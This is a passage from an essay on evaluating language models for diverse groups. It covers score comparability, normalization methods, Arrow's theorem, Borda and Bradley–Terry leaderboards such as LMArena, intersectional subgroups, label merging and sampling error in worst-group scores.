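Averaging across value dimensions also requires the dimensions to be comparable with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compelling rules for welfare with several dimensions require comparability across dimensions as well as across people. Suppose an evaluator measures helpfulness by average rating and safety by the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. Averaging the two implies a trade-off between helpfulness and safety that depends on the test. If the evaluator switches to harder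 safety prompts and the models' safety scores spread from 0.90–0.95 to 0.30–0.90, safety will influence the ranking far more, even though nobody decided that it matters more.

There may be no correct exchange rate between the scales. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that even one person's preferences can be incomplete, because some choices are incomparable. Philosophers often use a small improvement to distinguish incomparability from indifference. Someone might have no preference between a very safe model and a very helpful one, and still have none after the safe one becomes slightly safer. If they had been indifferent, the improvement would have made them prefer the safe one. Pareto comparison correctly leaves the two models unranked in such cases, whereas a mean always ranks them or scores them as tied.

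### What the usual repairs assume

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) treat people's utilities as comparable if some outside quantity raises everyone's utility by the same amount whenever it increases by one unit. In their simplest example, the quantity is a good that every person values at a constant rate. Model evaluation has no obvious equivalent. One more acceptable response in every hundred, for example, may matter more to a group that asks for medical advice than to one that asks for recipes.

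There may be more than one common unit, and sums in different units can rank the options differently. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing a unit takes further economic or ethical judgment. The usual fixes also require such judgment, since they make the scores look alike by assuming that something about the groups is equal.

Min–max scaling sets each group's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. Averaging the scaled scores is a version of relative utilitarianism, which Caradonna and Raines show is one of several possible choices of unit. Averaging them this way assumes that moving from the worst option to the best matters equally to every group. In the four-model example, Group 2's scores span 0.06 and Group 3's span 0.45, so a difference of 0.01 for Group 2 counts as much as a difference of 0.075 for Group 3.

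The scaled scores also depend on which models are in the comparison. The last column of the table adds a fifth model that scores 0 for Group 1 and matches Model A for the other two groups.

| Model | Equal-weight mean, raw scores | After min–max scaling | After scaling with a fifth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.948 |
| C | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.889 |
| D | 0.683 | 0.278 | 0.552 |

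Scaling moves Model A above Model D, and adding the fifth model moves it back below, even though the fifth model is no better than Model A for any group. This violates the first of the three conditions that d'Aspremont and Gevers started with. Evaluators can avoid the problem by fixing the endpoints in advance, but then they have to justify their choice of endpoints.

Z-scores subtract each group's average and divide by its standard deviation, which assumes that the groups are equally satisfied on average and that their opinions are equally spread out. This correction is reasonable if Group 3 gives low scores because its raters are harsh, but it hides the harm if every available model serves Group 3 badly. The average score across the four models is about 0.79 for Group 1 and 0.60 for Group 3, and z-scores set both averages to zero. Model D's lowest z-score then comes from Group 1, which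 accepts 74% of its responses, rather than from Group 3, which accepts 60%. Calculating z-scores for each rater instead of each group has the same fault, because it can't distinguish a rater who dislikes every response from one who is hard to please.

To adjust for a human ceiling, the evaluator divides a group's score by the best score that people achieve on the same task. In the example of the divided group, dividing by the ceilings of 0.90 and 0.40 gives both groups a score of 1. These scores fairly measure the model's skill at predicting answers, but they are misleading about how well the model serves people, because 60% of the divided group still get an answer they didn't choose. The evaluator also has to measure the ceiling, and in a small group an error in the ceiling becomes an error in the score.

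With anchored questions, raters in every group also judge the same few responses, called anchors, and the evaluator uses those ratings to line up the groups' scales. With one anchor, the evaluator can correct a shift. If Group 3 rates the anchor 0.10 lower than the other groups do, the evaluator adds 0.10 to Group 3's scores. With two anchors, the evaluator can also correct a stretch. If Group 1 rates them 2 and 4 while Group 3 rates them 2.5 and 3.5, doubling Group 3's ratings and subtracting 3 makes them match Group 1's.

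Of the four repairs, anchors come closest to supplying an outside quantity, but they work only if the groups find the anchors equally good. A response about religion or gender would be a bad anchor, since disagreement about such responses is what the evaluator wants to measure. A response that gives a plainly wrong train time or is in the wrong language would be safer, although neither shows how a group uses the scale when its values are at stake.

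Sen's partial comparability is often better than repairing the scales. The evaluator states how far the scales might differ and ranks two models only if every scale in that range gives the same order. Roberts quotes Sen's example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans, even if nobody can say by how much.

Nobody can justify an exact unit for each group's scale, but we can instead allow any group's unit to be up to twice as large as any other's. Model B then always has the highest equal-weight mean, and Model C the second highest. The order of Models A and D can change, because Model A moves slightly ahead if Group 1's unit is double the others'. With population weights, Model A leads Model B when the units are equal, but doubling Group 3's unit reverses their order.

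### A gap that narrowed and widened

Comparisons of inequality between groups raise the same questions about zeros and units. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could answer survey questions as a typical member of a group would. They used 2,012 Singapore respondents' answers to 214 World Values Survey questions. The model had to answer as, for example, a typical Chinese Buddhist Singaporean, and its target was the modal answer, the one that group chose most often. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this target may silence minorities within each group.

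Fine-tuning seven small open models on 50 groups raised their average accuracy from 0.450 to 0.624 on 48 other groups, which combined characteristics in ways the models hadn't seen in training, such as age with ethnicity. The average normalized error, the distance between the model's answer and the most common one as a fraction of the question's scale, fell by 0.096.

To measure inequality, the researchers subtracted the lowest group result from the highest and divided the difference by the highest. By this measure, the gap in accuracy narrowed from 0.240 to 0.179, but the gap in error widened from 0.280 to 0.336. Tan and colleagues conclude that accuracy can hide disparities, because fine-tuning may shrink errors most for groups that already had an advantage.

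A model can be equally accurate for two groups but have a larger error for one of them. For example, if it gets six out of ten answers right for each group, but its wrong answers are one point off for the first group and five points off for the second, the second group's error is five times as large.

Dividing the gap by the highest result also affects the comparison. Fine-tuning raised the highest accuracy, which belongs to the best-served group, and lowered the highest error, which belongs to the worst-served group, so a constant gap would seem to narrow on accuracy and widen on error. The results for 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models, show the size of this effect.

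| Measure | Absolute gap, before | Absolute gap, after | Relative gap, before | Relative gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.185 |
| Normalized error | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.259 | 0.326 |
| Closeness (1 − error) | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

For these groups, the absolute gap in accuracy grew by 0.017 and the absolute gap in error shrank by 0.011, but the relative gaps moved in the opposite directions. For the eight groups defined by ethnicity and religion, the absolute gap in error also shrank, from 0.043 to 0.034, while the relative gap grew.

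Malay people aged 55 to 64 had the largest error before and after training. Their error fell by 0.098, from 0.313 to 0.215, a 31% reduction. The error for Chinese people aged 25 to 34 fell by slightly less, 0.094, from 0.239 to 0.145, but this was a 39% reduction. Whether the gains were fair depends on whether equal treatment means equal absolute reductions or equal percentage reductions.

The last two rows of the table contain the same information, since closeness is 1 minus the error. Yet the relative gap in closeness narrowed while the relative gap in error widened. Tan and colleagues also report the standard deviation divided by the mean, which shows the same split between accuracy and error but also depends on where zero lies. Their finding that fine-tuning widened the disparity in error is therefore correct for the measure they chose, but it doesn't show that the worst-served groups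 fell further behind in absolute terms.

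## Ranking models with groups or users as voters

An evaluator who can't compare scores between groups can still have each group rank the models and treat the rankings as votes. Only the order of the models within a group matters, so it makes no difference if the groups use their scales differently. In the four-model example, the groups cast these votes:

- Group 1 (70%) ranks the models A, B, C, D.
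- Group 2 (20%) ranks them B, C, D, A.
- Group 3 (10%) ranks them C, B, D, A.

Under majority rule, one model beats another if more votes place it higher. If each group has one vote, Model B beats A with the votes of Groups 2 and 3, beats C with the votes of Groups 1 and 2, and beats D unanimously. The full ranking is B, C, D, A. If votes are weighted by population instead, Group 1 holds 70% of the total and decides every contest, so the full ranking matches Group 1's own ranking of A, B, C, D.

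These two rankings happen to match the ones from the equal-weight mean and the population-weighted mean, but votes don't reflect the size of a difference. If Model A's score for Group 1 fell from 0.90 to 0.79, Model B would have the higher population-weighted mean (0.772 to 0.723), but Model A would still win the weighted vote. With one vote per group, Model B's score for Group 3 could fall from 0.74 to 0.31 and B would still win all three of its contests.

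### Arrow's theorem for a leaderboard

Arrow's impossibility theorem covers every rule that turns rankings into a ranking. For a leaderboard with at least two groups and three models, it considers five conditions:

1. Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of group rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is a complete and consistent ranking. If X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
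3. Weak Pareto: if every group ranks X above Y, so does the leaderboard.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of X and Y on the leaderboard depends only on how each group orders those two. Adding or withdrawing a third model can't change it.
5. Non-dictatorship: no group gets its way on every pair of models regardless of what the other groups prefer.

No rule meets all five conditions. The population-weighted vote in the example meets the first four but fails the fifth, because Group 1 is a dictator. Majority rule with one vote per group fails the second, because majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three groups rank three models X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, and Z > X > Y. Two groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so every model loses to another.

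Other rules have the same problem, and a short argument shows why, at least for three groups and a rule that treats all groups alike and all models alike. By the independence condition, a 2–1 split between two models must always have the same outcome. If the majority's choice ranks higher, we get the cycle above, and if the minority's does, we get the same cycle in reverse, so the two models must tie. Suppose one group ranks the models Z, X, Y and the other two rank them X, Y, Z. Z has a 2–1 split with both X and Y, so it ties with both, which means that X and Y must tie with each other. But all three groups prefer X to Y, so the Pareto condition requires X to rank higher. Arrow's full proof drops the assumption of equal treatment and shows that only a dictatorship meets the first four conditions.

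The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so evaluators can avoid the problem by using comparable scores. A model's weighted mean, for example, stays the same when another model joins the comparison. The theorem also shows only that each rule fails for some combination of rankings, which may not be the one an evaluator has. And its conditions give minorities little protection. If a group loses every contest, that violates none of the conditions unless the same single group always wins.

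### Cycles on a real benchmark

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for these failures on HELM MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and HELM is an evaluation framework that also records how long models take and how much they write. The voters are metrics instead of groups of people, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows how three metrics rank three models on formal logic.

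| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time (seconds) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length (bytes) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is an easy threshold to meet, because they tried every set of three metrics from a list of six and looked for a cycle among any three of the 22 models. That allows up to 30,800 combinations in each subject.

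Majority rule did much better in a different test on the same benchmark. Across 198,702 combinations of subject, models and metrics, it gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, against 66.64% for random rankings. The 93.65% figure is inflated because four of the six metrics were slightly different measures of accuracy. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it fell to 80.84%. Consistent rankings were also less common with more models, falling from 98% for sets of three models to 80% for sets of nine when three metrics were used. Groups whose values conflict are probably more like accuracy and speed than like four measures of accuracy, so the lower figures are the better guide for a pluralistic leaderboard.

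### When majority ranking works

An evaluator can relax Arrow's universal domain condition, because the rule only has to work for the rankings that occur in the data. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns in rankings under which majority rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions. For two of them, single-peaked and group-separable rankings, this is guaranteed only if the number of voters is odd.

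Rankings are single-peaked if we can place the models along a line so that each voter likes models less the further they lie from the voter's favorite in either direction. Chatbots that differ only in how many car-free streets they favor might fit this pattern. The four-model example fits it with the models in the order A, B, C, D. Group 1's favorite is A, Group 2's is B and Group 3's is C. When rankings are single-peaked and each group has one vote, the middle favorite beats every other model, which is why Model B wins.

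Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models can be split into two blocks so that each voter ranks one block entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which block is better. The four-model example also meets this condition, because Group 1 places A above the other three models, Groups 2 and 3 place A below them, and all three groups place D below B and C.

The strictest pattern is distance restriction, which allows any two voters to disagree about at most one pair of models. Groups 1 and 2 disagree about three pairs, so they don't meet it. The condition suits metrics that measure nearly the same thing, but a pluralistic evaluation would have almost no disagreement to report if groups met it.

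On HELM MMLU, at least one of the patterns held in all 57 subjects for 1,620 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Single-peakedness held in all subjects for 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy metrics, but for only 33% of those that included an efficiency metric. On OpenML, where the voters were accuracy and two running times, only four of the 80 datasets fitted any of the patterns.

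Majority rule can still work when none of the patterns holds. On OpenML, it gave a consistent ranking for 40 datasets. For another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle. When there is neither a consistent ranking nor a single winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. This shortlist was shorter than the full list for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. The approach is sensible for groups of people too, because the leaderboard then ranks models only as far as the votes support.

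### Borda count and mean win rate

Leaderboards often avoid cycles by awarding points. In the Borda count, each group gives a model one point for every model ranked below it. A model's mean win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins across all groups and opponents. Without ties, dividing a model's Borda points by its number of comparisons gives its mean win rate, so the two methods produce the same ranking. HELM has used the mean win rate, and the round-robin score in the study by Petrova and colleagues is similar.

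The table shows Borda count results for the four-model example, first with one vote per group and then with each group's points weighted by population.

| Model | Rank in Group 1 | Rank in Group 2 | Rank in Group 3 | One vote per group | Population weights | Population weights, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
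| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | – |

With one vote per group, Model B wins seven of its nine comparisons (78%). The Borda count puts Model A above Model D by three points to two, although two of the three groups prefer D. If A and D were the only models, D would win by two points to one. Including Models B and C reverses the order because Group 1 prefers A to both, while no group prefers D to either.

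With population weights, Model B leads Model A by 2.2 to 2.1, so Group 1 no longer decides the winner alone. But without Model D, Model A leads by 1.4 to 1.2. Including D adds a full point to B's score, because every group prefers B to D, but only 0.7 to A's, because Groups 2 and 3 prefer D to A. Including Model D therefore changes the winner, even though Models B and C both dominate it. A company that sells Model B could exploit this by entering a weaker model that minorities prefer to Model A.

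This is a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it occurs with real models too. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history by their average rank for accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to a Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model changed the order of at least one pair among the original 15. Each subject has 105 such pairs, so these reversals are common but may leave most of the leaderboard unchanged.

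In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) compared how sensitive different rules are to adding systems. They treated tasks as voters on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with results for 30 systems. They started with two random systems, added others one at a time, and counted how often the order of the original two changed. The order never changed under the mean. It changed about three times on average under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of majority contests it wins minus the number it loses, and about eight times under the Borda count. The Copeland rule was more stable than the Borda count but produced more ties. Replacing the mean with a voting rule also moved the human baseline up the ranking by as many as 13 places.

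Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treated benchmark tasks as voters and applied Arrow's theorem. They then added weaker models to 11 benchmarks that combine rankings and measured how much the order of the best models changed. In seven benchmarks that average scores, they added random labels to some tasks, which brings the models' scores on those tasks closer together without favoring any model. In both cases, the more the tasks disagreed about the models, the more an irrelevant change could move the overall ranking. This is a problem for pluralistic leaderboards, which include different voters because they disagree.

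### One quality score per model

Many leaderboards collect votes from individual users instead of rankings from groups. On LMArena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Nobody compares all the models, so the site estimates a ranking from millions of separate contests using the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models:

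P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₓ − θᵧ)))

Here θₓ is the quality score of model x. The site chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable, then sorts the models by score. Each model has one score for all users. Users can still vote differently, but the formula treats their disagreement as chance, so it cannot represent one kind of user who prefers x and another who prefers y.

A Bradley–Terry ranking is closely related to the Borda count. The best-fitting scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If users compare every pair equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by win rate. Real users see some pairs more often than others, but LMArena's method gives less weight to votes on common pairs, which brings its ranking close to this case. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard can therefore share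 the Borda count's sensitivity to which models take part.

### Two electorates with identical results

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with six models and two electorates to show what a single score can conceal. One electorate is split into two opposing camps, and the other is a mixture of ten small blocs.

| Electorate | Share of users | Ranking, best to worst |
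|---|---|---|
| Split | 60% | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| Split | 40% | f, e, d, c, b, a |
| Mixed | 10% | a, b, c, f, d, e |
| Mixed | 10% | c, b, d, f, e, a |
| Mixed | 10% | c, d, a, f, b, e |
| Mixed | 10% | a, e, b, f, d, c |
| Mixed | 10% | b, e, d, f, a, c |
| Mixed | 10% | a, d, e, f, c, b |
| Mixed | 10% | a, d, e, f, b, c |
| Mixed | 10% | b, c, e, f, a, d |
| Mixed | 10% | b, c, e, f, d, a |
| Mixed | 10% | a, c, d, f, e, b |

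In every pair, 60% of users in each electorate prefer the alphabetically earlier model. The Bradley–Terry ranking depends only on these pairwise results, so it is a, b, c, d, e, f in both.

Suppose each user tries the top three models on the leaderboard and keeps the one they like best. In the mixed electorate, everyone's favorite is among a, b and c. In the split electorate, 40% of users rank the top three models below all the others, and their favorite, f, is in last place.

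The Bradley–Terry model also describes these votes poorly. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each contest. The model multiplies these odds, so a should beat c with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. By the same logic, a should beat f 88% of the time. The best-fitting scores are a compromise that predicts about 53% for a against b and about 66% for a against f, but the true figure is 60% for both. A site that checked its predictions could notice this misfit, but couldn't use it to tell which electorate it had, because the misfit is the same in both.

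The pairwise totals don't show which votes came from the same person. In the split electorate, everyone who prefers f to a also prefers f to b, whereas in the mixed electorate nobody has both preferences. A site can distinguish the two electorates only if it collects several votes from each user and records which user cast them.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for whether a leaderboard leaves out a large faction. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The idea is that k places should be enough to give any faction larger than 1/k of the users a model it likes. A ranking passes if its top k is locally stable for every k.

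In the split electorate, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. This exceeds the one-third limit for a top three, so the Bradley–Terry ranking fails. It also fails for the top four and the top five, where the limits are 25% and 20%. Moving f to second place fixes all three failures, because every user's favorite is then in the top two. In the mixed electorate, the original ranking passes at every length.

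But local stability does little for small groups. In a list of k models, it protects a faction only if the faction has more than 1/k of users, so a group with 10% of users has no protection in lists of ten or fewer. It doesn't restrict which model ranks first, because a faction would need more than 100% of users to block a model there. If everyone in each group of the four-model example votes as the group does, the population-weighted ranking A, B, C, D passes the test at every list length, although Group 3 rejects seven in ten of the winner's responses. Like other methods that count votes, the test also doesn't measure how strongly users prefer one model to another.

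### The LMArena simulation

To see whether Bradley–Terry rankings fail this test in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated an electorate from LMArena data. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each category stood for one type of user, whose share of the electorate equaled the category's share of the votes. The user types therefore reflect what people asked about, rather than observed demographic groups or shared values.

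Users of the same type had similar but not identical rankings, and a parameter φ controlled how much they varied. At φ = 0.1, each additional pair of models that a user orders differently from their type's ranking makes that user's ranking one tenth as likely. At φ = 0.9, each additional pair makes it only 10% less likely, so the types are almost indistinguishable.

| Variation within types | Lengths at which the Bradley–Terry list fails | Lengths at which the proposed methods fail |
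|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.1 | Top four and top five | None |
| φ = 0.5 | Top five | None |
| φ = 0.9 | None | None |

The failures seem to come mainly from one model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranked first in two categories that together make up 30% of the simulated users, but sixth in the overall Bradley–Terry ranking. A group of 30% falls below the 33% threshold for a top three but exceeds the thresholds for a top four or five. A top six includes the preview, which ends the violation.

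The practical harm here would be small. The top-ranked model was the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the users whom the list "excluded" could choose a model closely related to their favorite. The simulation shows that Bradley–Terry rankings can fail the test with realistic data, but its clearest failure doesn't involve a neglected minority. An electorate built from people's values could produce worse failures or none.

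### How the proposed method works

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a method that asks each user to compare several pairs of models and builds a list of models in rounds. Each round generates many possible sets of models and picks the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. Users judge a set by their favorite model in it, and they are satisfied if they like the chosen set at least as much as roughly a quarter of the alternatives. The next round considers only the users who are still unsatisfied, so a faction that the first models don't serve has more influence over later choices. Each round reduces the unsatisfied share of users to about a quarter of its previous size.

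This procedure produces a list of a fixed length, and the researchers turn it into a ranking in two ways. The first makes separate lists of one, two, four, eight and more models and joins them in that order, leaving out repeats. The second adds one model per round and ranks the models in the order they were added.

Only the version that joins lists has a mathematical guarantee. For a list of fixed length k, the share of users who prefer an outside model to the whole list is at most slightly more than 16/k. Joining the lists multiplies this bound by four, to about 64/k. The bound exceeds 100% for the top 64 places of a ranking, so it guarantees nothing there, and the simulated leaderboard had only 20 models. The evidence that the method helps on leaderboards of ordinary length therefore comes from the simulation, in which the version without a guarantee did slightly better.

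The method would also be harder to run than LMArena's current system. In one simulated run, the version that joins lists drew on 39,080 users, and the typical user made 24 comparisons. It has to choose each user's next pair of models based on earlier answers, so it can't use votes a site has already collected. It also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking, but a real user may prefer one model for poetry and another for code.

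### Separate rankings by language

Another option is to publish several rankings. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) divided about 89,000 decisive LMArena votes on 52 models by the language of the conversation, covering 116 languages. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last in a ranking based on Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. For each of the overall top five, the rank within a language family differed from the overall rank by an average of 5 to 14 places.

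These differences come from real users' votes, unlike those in the simulation by Haghtalab and colleagues, but many of the groups are very small. Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, although 52 models make 1,326 possible pairs. In such a small group, a model may have only a few contests, and if it wins them all, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry score grows without limit. The researchers take the much wider spread of scores within languages as a sign that users of a language agree with one another, but sparse data can produce the same pattern. They found narrower spreads in random groups of votes, which is good evidence for their view only if those groups were as small as the language groups.

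They also report that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single overall ranking. A vote is covered if at least one of the rankings gives the actual winner a high enough probability. High coverage doesn't show that users fall into five groups with different preferences, because just two rankings can cover every vote even if users vote at random. If a ranking has large gaps between its scores, then for every vote either that ranking or its exact reverse will give the winner a high probability.

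Even a reliable difference between languages might not reflect a difference in values. Grok-4 could rank low among Arabic speakers because they want something different from a chatbot, or because its Arabic is poor. The data also doesn't show who cast each vote, so Moondra and colleagues can't separate disagreement between users from inconsistent votes by the same user.

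## Choosing groups and measuring them reliably

A group's score is an average over its members, so it can hide differences between their individual scores. Suppose a profile shows a score of 0.75 for two groups. In the first, every member finds three quarters of the responses acceptable. In the second, three quarters of the members accept every response and the rest accept none. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by collecting several judgments from each person. The report can then include, for example, the share of members whose own score is below 0.50, which is zero in the first group and 25% in the second.

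People within real groups disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. It was lowest among conservatives (0.33) and highest among Black participants (0.44).

### What different groupings reveal

Evaluators usually define groups by demography, partly because the census gives each group's share of the population. These groups can reveal that a model serves women worse than men, but an attribute that matters for one value dimension may not matter for another. In the data from Ali and colleagues, gender affected ratings of toxicity and stereotypical bias but not of emotional awareness, while ethnicity affected emotional awareness but not toxicity. The differences can also be smaller than they sound. The finding that men rated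 responses "18% less toxic" refers to odds, so if 40% of women agree that a response is toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would too.

Grouping by country is convenient because international surveys supply real answers to compare with. But Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between the United States and Germany on any of their five dimensions, so a profile by country alone would have missed the differences by gender, politics and ethnicity in their data.

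Groups based on a shared viewpoint, such as OvertonBench's clusters, most closely reflect the disagreement that pluralistic alignment is about, and they can identify a minority that no census category matches. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected harm ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people. Disagreement depended partly on the raters' education and their past experience of toxicity, and few evaluators would think to ask about the second. But the census doesn't give viewpoint groups' shares of the population, and the groups can change from one question to the next. They also don't show whether the people a model fails are mostly old, poor or from one region. If the evaluator sorts people by the same judgments that go into the scores, the groups will differ because of how they were formed, so the evaluator needs separate judgments for the sorting.

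With any of these groupings, an evaluator may be tempted to treat a group as having one opinion. Even the full spread of answers to each question may not show how individuals' answers are related. If half of a group supports one policy and half supports a second, the same people might support both, or each person might support exactly one. The results for each question would be identical in either case. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models with survey respondents on how answers to different questions are related, as well as on each question separately.

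### A failing cell between passing groups

Profiles by age and by gender can both look fine even when the model fails people in one combination of the two. Each cell in this hypothetical example shows the share of responses that people in that group find acceptable, with the group's share of the population in brackets.

| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.80 (40%) | 0.80 (35%) | 0.80 |
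| 60 and over | 0.40 (10%) | 0.90 (15%) | 0.70 |
| All ages | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.775 |

Both age groups and both genders meet a floor of 0.70, but women aged 60 and over reject six in ten responses. Their low score has little effect on the figure for women because most of the women are under 60, and older men's high score offsets it in the figure for older people.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. In their example, a classifier accepts all Black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women. They found similar violations when applying standard machine learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)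 reports that even algorithms designed to make results fair often succeed for single attributes but leave substantial gaps for combinations of them.

Scoring every combination quickly produces tiny cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often drop such cells or merge them into an "other" category. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required at least 100 cases per cell, which left its table of real test results very sparse.

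An evaluator also cannot demand good results for every conceivable subgroup. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, if we define that set afterwards. They check a family of subgroups fixed in advance, such as all combinations of certain attributes. Their measure multiplies a subgroup's gap from the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, so small groups again get little weight. The women aged 60 and over score 0.375 below the overall mean, but on this measure a gap of 0.094 in a group four times as large would count as much.

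### Merging labels before scoring

A minority's ratings can also disappear before anyone calculates scores, because many datasets keep only one label per response, the majority vote of several raters. Suppose seven of the ten raters of each response come from Group 1 and agree with one another. They decide every label, and the single rater from Group 3 never changes one. Majority voting also exaggerates the majority's view, so if 60% of a large panel finds each response acceptable, the merged labels give the model a score of 1.00. Nobody can recover the groups' scores from the merged labels.

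Ali and colleagues tested how merging affects training. They formed five sets of labels from the same toxicity ratings and used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average change in this score from the untrained models.

| Labels | How the researchers formed them | Change in toxicity |
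|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | Took the mean and rounded it to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Took the most common rating and broke ties at random | −0.158 |
| Random rater | Took one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Kept only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did (0.242/0.158 ≈ 1.53). Some of the differences could come from the amount of data, since keeping everything uses 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, while requiring full consensus discards about 85% of the responses. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping everything, even though it leaves one label per response, as majority voting does. Majority voting probably did poorly because each response had only about three raters, who often give three different ratings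 on a five-point scale. The tie-break then picks one at random, which would explain why majority voting did little better than choosing a random rater.

Ali and colleagues conclude that merging ratings suppresses minority perspectives and weakens alignment. The strong result for averaging complicates that conclusion, because an average doesn't preserve who disagreed either. No demographic group rated the trained models' responses, so the experiment shows that majority voting discards useful information, but not that minorities were better served without it.

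### Sampling error and the worst group

Even when the groups are well chosen and the labels unmerged, a score from a sample will differ from the true score by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a share p estimated from n independent judgments, it is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 50 judgments and a true score of 0.75, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.061, and the 95% range is roughly 0.63 to 0.87. This formula fails for extreme results in small groups; for example, if ten out of ten responses are acceptable, it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 0.72 to 1.00. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance across groups of patients, uses this interval.

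A wide range makes real differences easy to miss. In the study by Ali and colleagues, Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, and the estimate for Middle Eastern and North African participants was the same. Only the first result was statistically significant (p = 0.001 versus p = 0.10), because there were 138 Black participants and 23 Middle Eastern and North African participants. Herlihy and colleagues warn against treating a nonsignificant result like the second as evidence that there is no difference.

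Chance can push a single group's score up or down, but it biases the worst-group score downwards, because the lowest score tends to come from a group whose sample happened to score low. If ten groups all truly score 0.75 and each has 50 judgments, the standard error of each group's score is about 0.061. The lowest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-group score is about 0.75 − 1.54 × 0.061 ≈ 0.66. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of groups and judgments.

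| Number of groups, all truly at 0.75 | 50 judgments each | 200 judgments each | 1,000 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

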